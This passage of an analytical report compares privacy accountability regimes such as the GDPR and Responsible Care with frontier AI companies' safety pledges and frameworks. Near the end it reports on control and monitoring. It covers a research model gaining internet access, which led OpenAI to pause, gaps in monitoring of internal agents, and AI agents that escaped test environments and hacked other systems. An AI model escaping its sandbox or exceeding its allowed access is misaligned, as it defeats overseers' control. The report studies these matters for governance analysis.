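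Bamberger and Mulligan disagree more directly with Waldman about vague rules. They thought open-ended standards gave good officers room to push their companies beyond the legal minimum, while Waldman thought such standards let companies decide what the law meant. Both effects seem likely, and which is stronger probably depends on how powerful the officer is and whether a regulator will punish a self-serving interpretation. More specific rules do not obviously solve the problem, because France and Spain had more prescriptive systems and the result there was box-ticking. Edelman's theory is consistent with this too, since a company can respond to a rule that specifies a procedure by carrying out the procedure and nothing else.

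The two sides agree that regulators made a difference. Bamberger and Mulligan's privacy officers credited the FTC with much of their influence, and Waldman found that companies which had faced strong regulatory intervention did better at making privacy part of design. Waldman's finding fits poorly with the Google interviews, since Google was under an FTC order for most of the period its former employees described.

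## Did accountability work better once penalties stood behind it?

Each FTC order bound one company, but since 25 May 2018 the EU's GDPR has placed similar duties on nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU, and regulators can fine any of them for a first offence. If penalties were the main thing the earlier programmes lacked, companies in Europe should have started treating data differently that summer. Some did, but the change that researchers measured best, a fall in the number of outside firms working behind the scenes on websites, had mostly disappeared by the end of the year.

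### What the law requires

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out basic principles, such as collecting no more data than a purpose needs and deleting it afterwards. It makes each company responsible for following them and requires it to be "able to demonstrate compliance". Canada's privacy commissioner lost the first round against Facebook in court because he had too little evidence about users' consent. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company that relies on consent has to be able to prove it.

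A company must keep records of its processing, in some cases appoint a data protection officer, and report any breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

The duty closest to product decisions is the data protection impact assessment, which a company must complete before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people. The grocery chain with the loyalty app would almost certainly need one, because it wants to track customers' locations and record their pharmacy purchases on a large scale. It would have to describe the app, assess whether the tracking is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, judge the risks to customers and list its safeguards. According to former employees, nobody asked Google's engineers the question about necessity.

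If the risk is still high after the safeguards, the chain must consult the regulator before launch. The regulator has up to eight weeks to respond, or 14 in complex cases, and can forbid the project. But the chain itself decides whether the remaining risk is high and doesn't have to publish the assessment, so an optimistic privacy officer could avoid the regulator altogether.

A company that skips an impact assessment, keeps no records or fails to report a breach can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit doubles, to €20 million or 4%, for breaking the basic principles, ignoring people's rights or disobeying a regulator's order. On paper, at least, the law does not reward symbolic compliance, because a company that completed a perfect assessment and then tracked customers needlessly would risk a bigger fine than one that skipped the assessment.

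### Did the voluntary programmes lead to the law?

Most of the programmes came too late to be a cause. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, three months before Canada's commissioners published their guide and two years before the Hong Kong pledge. Some of the duties were also much older. German law had required many companies to appoint a data protection officer since 1977.

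The Galway project, which included several European regulators, is a better candidate because it came first. In July 2010, nine months after the project published its five elements, the joint body of the EU's national regulators recommended writing an accountability principle into the law, including a duty to show compliance on request. Galway probably supplied some of the vocabulary and made the idea respectable to business. But the regulators who wanted the duty already had powers under the 1995 law and were trying to make that law work better, so they may well have proposed the same duty without Galway.

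Voluntary programmes have not reliably turned into law elsewhere either, as the long delays in Canada and Hong Kong show. They did give legislators a ready-made list of duties, which is useful when a scandal creates demand for a law, but they don't seem to have created that demand.

### What happened to the vendors behind websites

A web page usually loads code from several other firms, which may measure its audience, place advertisements or run its videos. Many of these firms collect data about the visitor. Anyone can detect their code from outside, so researchers can check what a website does without relying on what its owner says. Relying on what owners said was the weakness of the 2018 regulators' sweep.

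Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites in many countries. In the week after the GDPR took effect, these sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. This is evidence about outcomes, because fewer vendors generally means fewer firms receiving a visitor's data.

As a side effect, the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, because websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors. The relative shares of vendors owned by Facebook and Google rose. Visitors' data went to fewer companies, but a larger share of it went to these two, which were already under FTC privacy orders.

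Johnson and colleagues found that both the drop in vendors and the rise in concentration had faded overall by the end of 2018. The effect persisted only in the category of advertising vendors that regulators scrutinised most.

One explanation is that website owners panicked in May, waited for enforcement and relaxed when little came. France's regulator imposed the first large GDPR fine, €50 million on Google, only in January 2019. Another explanation is that website owners removed vendors while they sorted out contracts and consent screens, then brought them back lawfully. A count of vendors can't show which explanation is right. The persistence in advertising fits the first slightly better, since website owners had good reason to be careful where regulators were looking. But regulators concentrated on advertising because it was the most intrusive use of data, and it may also have been the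 hardest to make lawful.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020), an earlier version of the research, reported that websites facing greater penalties under the GDPR dropped more vendors. This is the most direct evidence in this literature that the threat of a fine changed conduct. But the study was not an experiment, and websites facing greater penalties probably also had more legal advice, which may have led them to drop vendors.

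The design is also weak because the GDPR took effect for everyone on the same day and covers many foreign websites with European visitors, so there is no clean comparison group of similar sites. A sudden 15% fall in one week is still hard to explain by anything other than the law. The slow rebound over the following months is much harder to interpret, because websites were adding vendors for many other reasons.

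In the Marketing Science Institute interview *How the GDPR Impacted Firms' Online Visibility and Revenues*, Goldberg described a second set of data, from the analytics dashboards of about 1,000 firms. Recorded page views and online revenue both fell by roughly 12 percentage points after the law took effect. The firms could have lost business, or more customers could have refused tracking. Customers who refuse may still visit the site and buy something, but the dashboard no longer records them. If that explains much of the fall, some people were using the choice the law gave them.

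### Lancieri's review

*Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri, 2022) reviewed 26 studies of the effects of the GDPR and California's privacy law, and none found a meaningful improvement in people's privacy. Lancieri describes an "enforcement gap", a wide difference between the protections in the law and what companies do in response. Market pressure, lawsuits by people a company has harmed, and regulators are supposed to close this gap.

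Much depends on what counts as "meaningful". A 15% cut in vendors that fades within seven months is an improvement, but most people would not have noticed it. The review also combines two laws with different enforcement systems, and counting studies with disappointing results doesn't show how large an effect they might have missed. Researchers mostly study what they can observe from outside, such as trackers and privacy notices, so they would miss a supermarket that stopped keeping old purchase histories because of the GDPR.

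Still, 26 studies without one clear success is a poor record for a law with fines of up to 4% of turnover. Defenders of the GDPR could reasonably say that it prevented things from getting worse, since companies had strong commercial reasons to collect more data every year. Testing that would require a comparable economy without the law, which doesn't exist.

### Do compulsory assessments change projects?

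The public cases are mixed. In July 2020 the British government admitted that it had launched its Covid-19 contact-tracing programme in England two months earlier without completing the required impact assessment. The programme collected names, contact details and health information from very large numbers of people, which made it the kind of project the duty was written for. Like Hong Kong's testing department, the government had the excuse of an emergency, but it admitted the omission only after a campaign group threatened to go to court.

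An assessment of Microsoft Office had much more effect. The Dutch justice ministry commissioned it in 2018 because about 300,000 government employees used the software. The assessors identified eight high risks and found that Office sent Microsoft detailed data about how people used it, without properly telling them. The ministry warned that it might take the matter to the Dutch regulator if Microsoft did not do enough. Microsoft changed the software and its contract, and by July 2019 a follow-up concluded that it had dealt with the eight risks in the desktop version, though not in some of the online and mobile versions.

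This assessment changed a product used far beyond the Netherlands. But the people who did it worked for the customer, not the company that made the product. They could bargain with a large contract and turn to a regulator if that failed. Impact assessments are more often written by someone like the privacy officer at the grocery chain, who has neither advantage.

Two cases are too few to estimate a rate. A regulator could estimate one from a random sample of assessments, as the FTC could with Meta's product reviews, but no EU regulator appears to have published one.

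### Stricter cases and lighter duties

Enforcement has become much heavier since 2018. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access Europeans' data and the company had failed to verify and demonstrate that the data was adequately protected there. TikTok had told investigators that it did not store Europeans' data in China, but shortly before the decision it told them it had found some there. Because TikTok had a duty to demonstrate compliance, the regulator could act on its failure to prove its safeguards without having to prove that anyone had misused the data. TikTok said it would appeal.

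Large fines have continued in 2026. *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a collection of reports from the German digital rights site Netzpolitik, includes one about a record penalty for a Microsoft subsidiary over sensitive data from the dating app Grindr.

At the same time, the EU is loosening some of the duties. In November 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Omnibus IV package, which will free some companies with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping a full record of their data processing. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reports that the duties stay in place for high-risk activities. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026), the package creates a new category of company with fewer than 1,000 employees and turnover of up to €200 million, and the Council, which represents the member states, still has to adopt it formally.

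The GDPR already exempted firms with fewer than 250 employees from record-keeping, but only if they handled data occasionally and at low risk, so few qualified. Extending the exemption will save paperwork that often changed nothing, but it also weakens what is arguably the most useful part of the programme. A company can't easily tell that a database is high risk if it has forgotten it exists, as happened at Hong Kong Broadband.

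In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second package, the Digital Omnibus, which goes further. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. Companies would have to report a breach to the regulator only when it was likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. A common EU list of projects that need an impact assessment would replace the national lists.

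The common list is a sensible change. The breach proposal is harder to defend on the evidence, because the company alone would decide whether the risk was high, and Cathay Pacific stayed silent for seven months when it had that discretion. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have put some data outside the law. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept".

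The member states rejected that part. Their position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition. It adds wording on pseudonymisation, a technique that makes data harder to link to a person, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). It would also make it easier to train AI models on sensitive data, subject to safeguards. White noted in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Parliament still had to agree its own position before final negotiations could begin.

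These changes do not seem to be based on measurements of which duties protect people. Netzpolitik reports that the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus without a full impact assessment, and that the European Trade Union Institute, in a study, expects it to weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used their right to see their data to defend their rights at work. Trade unions have an interest in the study's conclusion, but the Commission could have answered them in a proper assessment.

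### What the chemical industry promised

Privacy research has no good comparison between companies that promised to behave better and similar companies that didn't, but environmental research does. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, set up a programme called Responsible Care. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed, partly because a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands.

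The programme closely resembled privacy accountability. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. The codes did not specify how much a company should cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year, and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but it had never done so for failing to meet the requirements.

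King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that American plants must report to the government each year, covering 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996:

1. They added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by how toxic each one is. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
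2. They estimated how much a plant of that size, making that kind of product, would normally emit in that year.
3. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the estimate.
4. They combined the scores for each company's plants and compared how members and non-members changed from year to year.

Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and product were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not help.

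The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A chart of members' emissions alone would have shown a large fall, which the association could honestly have presented as success. But non-members were improving too, and after 1990 their improvement sped up while members' did not. Most of the evidence in favour of privacy programmes likewise consists of companies describing their own progress, with no comparison group.

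King and Lenox had reservations about their data. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. The models explained little of the variation in pollution, which tends to jump when a plant installs new equipment. Responsible Care also covered more than emissions, such as accidents. The study concerns a single programme.

They compared it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which seems to have worked. The institute inspected its members and twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, and called the regulator the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The threat of government action may not be the only reason the institute worked,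 because nuclear operators were also few and competed less than chemical companies do. But there is an economic reason to expect self-regulation to struggle without such a threat. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often bears the cost of failing to self-regulate, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

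In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and started a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King has since written, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. Repeating the comparison of members and non-members with the verifiers in place would be more convincing.

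### When companies kept their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), the law professor Jodi Short and Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School studied what distinguishes companies that keep a promise to police themselves from those that don't. They looked at American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and fixed them. Some plants that took up the offer improved, while for others the commitment was only symbolic.

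Plants were more likely to keep their commitments if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments.

The second result suggests that penalties are not the whole answer. Short and Toffel explain it by arguing that coercion can undermine a company's own willingness to do the right thing. Selection could also produce this pattern, because plants that volunteer unprompted were probably better run to begin with, while those that sign up after a warning may only want to avoid further scrutiny. Under either explanation, commitments made under threat seem less reliable than those made freely.

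This does not mean that promises work without penalties, because every plant in the study was already subject to the Clean Air Act, which regulators could enforce with fines. None of the plants resembled the signatories of the Hong Kong pledge in that respect. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. Inspectors also don't choose plants at random, so some of the difference they appear to make could reflect which plants they visit.

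Dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, and in the Clean Air Act study the companies with bad records were the least likely to keep their promises. A voluntary programme may therefore have the least effect on the companies that most need it, even if they are more likely to join.

### Inspection, threat and the size of the penalty

Inspection has the strongest support. Closely watched plants kept their promises more often, websites stayed cautious in the category that regulators examined most, and the nuclear industry's programme had inspectors. Responsible Care had none when King and Lenox studied it, and it achieved nothing measurable. These comparisons have different flaws, so a single mistake is less likely to explain them all. They also fit what happened at Meta, where assessors found far more once they had to test the evidence themselves.

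The evidence that a background threat of penalties helps is nearly as good. Websites with more to lose from penalties dropped more vendors, and the self-policing plants and the nuclear operators all had a regulator overseeing them. The threat seems to work best when it is permanent and general. Judging by the Clean Air Act plants, threatening one company to get a promise from it does less.

These studies are weak evidence on the effect of larger penalties, because none of them separates how large a fine could be from how likely it was. Suppose the grocery chain has a turnover of €2 billion, so its maximum fine is €80 million. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of receiving that fine, the expected cost of breaking the law is €80,000, which the marketing department would probably accept. If the maximum were ten times smaller but the chance were one in 50, the expected cost would double to €160,000.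 An €80 million fine would frighten a board more than this arithmetic implies, but a regulator with a limited budget would probably still achieve more by making fines more likely than by raising the maximum.

Chemical pollution is also easier to study than privacy. King and Lenox could do their research only because American law made plants report their emissions every year, whether or not they had joined the programme. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The GDPR requires companies to keep records of what they do with personal data, but companies show these records to the regulator on request, not to the public. A researcher who can count the vendors on a supermarket's website still cannot find out whether the supermarket deleted last year's pharmacy records.

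## What have frontier AI companies promised, and have they kept it?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023 they have made joint safety pledges to governments, and each has written its own rules for testing models and holding back dangerous ones. They have mostly kept their promises to test and publish, though sometimes late. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their promises to hold back dangerous models, but both halted some of their work in the autumn of 2026.

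### Promises to governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text. The companies agreed to:

1. have insiders and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking (red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
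3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run it;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how they did in safety tests;
7. research AI's risks to society;
8. support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

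The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first seven companies applied the commitments only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company could release another model as good as GPT-4 without having to follow them. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, and nobody was responsible for checking that they did.

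Four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed a further-reaching pledge, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Each company promised to decide what level of risk it considered intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and publish this as a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its own limits.

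The latest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

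### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research. The last of these works as follows for research on AI itself:

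1. **Threshold.** Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. It also treats it as met if AI progress is running at double its previous rate, plausibly because of automation. Suppose that a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would squeeze two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.
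2. **Test.** No single exam settles the question, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will. In February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. But Anthropic admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would like.
3. **Safeguards.** Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by models. It also plans ambitious security research and regular checks for misaligned behaviour. A second, tougher list is a recommendation for the whole industry. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the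 second list on its own.
4. **Decision.** The chief executive and a designated safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks anyway, the board must approve it too. So must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that exists to keep the company to its public mission.

By its own account, Anthropic reached this threshold in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two of its documents. In the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing for its stock market listing the next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

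As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But an outsider could hardly have predicted the answer from the definition. The choice of document also matters, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a share prospectus, so it has more reason to be careful there than in a voluntary policy.

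Outsiders have a limited role in this process. If Anthropic's regular Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete copy and publish an opinion. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on companies like it for revenue. This rule is stricter than the one under which PwC assessed Facebook. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual review of whether it followed its own policy, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it won't show whether the policy reduced risk.

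### How companies scored on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most detailed check on the 2023 pledge. Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. Under the seventh commitment, for example, they asked whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children.

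They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed on 363 of the 480 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
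| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, earning eight of 48 points, or 17%. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, which doesn't match the individual scores.) Eleven companies scored zero on this, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. The second-lowest score, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, even though companies have an obvious reason to advertise such rewards.

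Companies scored even lower on some individual questions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. They were also the only companies to red-team for every danger the commitment listed. No company met the criterion on helping citizens understand the technology.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted missing evidence as a zero. The companies agreed to publish reports but never agreed to make the rest of their work public, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Still, every question about weights got a public answer from at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

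High scores can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but many earned those points because they did not make models that produce sound or images. The eight that did averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any helpful step, whatever else the company was doing. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

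The study cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments, but testing that would have required scores from before July 2023. They recommended that companies report, six months after making a pledge, what they had done about each part of it, partly to show whether they were doing anything they would not have done anyway.

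Journalists found a similar pattern. For the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting.

### Deadlines met and missed

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before signing or at around the same time. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs between 3 February 2025 and 10 February, when the Paris summit opened. Elon Musk's xAI released a draft and said a final version would follow within three months. It published that version in August, about three months late. Some signatories, including the French developer Mistral, had published no framework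 by the deadline.

Most of the leading companies met the deadline, and the cluster of frameworks in the final week suggests that it had an effect. Three large companies are unlikely to have finished theirs within eight days of each other by chance.

Companies were less reliable about safety reports, which tell outsiders how a particular model did in its tests. A report published after launch comes too late for outsiders to judge beforehand whether the launch is safe. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. Google described the March release as experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies defended themselves by classing the model or its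 release as a type that, on their reading, the promise did not cover.

Anthropic has been fairly open about its own lapses. In October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the specified test tasks without first updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.
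- In one area, it did not design the tests to provide the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic thought that none of these breaches had posed more than minimal risk, which is believable for models of that time. But its response shows that a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by changing either the rule or its conduct. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, reworded the passage on test tasks, and noted in the new policy that it couldn't yet predict safety margins with confidence. Only the problem with missing techniques led mainly to better tracking.

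Anthropic has also kept some promises early. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with reward schemes that ran from April to September. The company assessed its own result, but the goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it.

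### How the companies rewrote their frameworks

The 14 May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It also made a small change, excluding sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model, from the threats that the next level of security had to withstand. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied that level of security for the first time.

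The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

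The argument is somewhat persuasive, since a model that nobody releases does not make a rival's model safer. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the original promise in 2023. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before learning what it would lose by keeping it.

In return, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the changes to the policy since the previous report and covers models that Anthropic had not released. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, found these documents valuable but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worried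 that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI had already loosened its rules ten months earlier. The first version of its Preparedness Framework barred the release of any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the release of a "high" risk model with enough safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that before adjusting its requirements in response to a rival, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

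OpenAI also stopped treating manipulation as a risk to test for under the framework, and said it would address it through its terms of service and monitoring. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, found the new version's structure more sensible and welcomed its coverage of misaligned models used inside the company. But the commentary concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

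Google DeepMind published its safety framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped manipulation from its own framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews to some models it uses only internally.

The companies have not settled on stable rules. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the later edits strengthened it, such as an April change that gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer. But outsiders have to work out which version applied at the time before they can judge whether Anthropic kept its word.

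### When companies held back

The clearest evidence that these promises affected what companies did would be a model that a company delayed or restricted because of them. Several models may qualify, though the link to the promises is stronger for some than for others.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic training make weapons, and under its policy that doubt was a reason to act. This is probably the best example of a framework working as intended, even though Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement the week before.

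In 2026 Anthropic restricted its more powerful Mythos model to trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks. By June it had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced training now runs with no live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Because the pause followed an incident rather than a test result, it shows that OpenAI will stop when something goes visibly wrong, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a test predicted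 danger and nothing had happened yet.

That October, outside evaluators reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

On 30 November, 20 days after announcing that it had met its threshold for automated research, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. It had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*) and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

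The current policy did not clearly oblige Anthropic to do this. Its firmest promise to delay applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, although the company is free to pause at any time. Criticism from the AI safety community may have played a part. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. A single day's trading is weak evidence against the fear that investors would punish a company for slowing down.

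Anthropic's chief executive does not want to rely on such decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would cover risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and the overall pace of development. Anthropic had already committed to admitting such evaluators, and Amodei reported that it had begun working with them. Amodei also argued that good practice spreads without a law, because recruits choose the company with the better practice and its rivals then copy it. The evidence is Amodei's own experience of hiring, which has some value, but the argument flatters the company Amodei runs.

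### Which promises are now law

Three laws have turned parts of these promises into duties.

| Law | Duties apply from | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
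| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's duties are the broadest. A company whose model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The security duty covers model weights, the item on which companies did worst in Wang and colleagues' study. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, including a written safety framework and a report to the Commission on each model. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused.

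Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. By 4 December it was preparing to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts some research, and The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the exemption covers this kind of testing.

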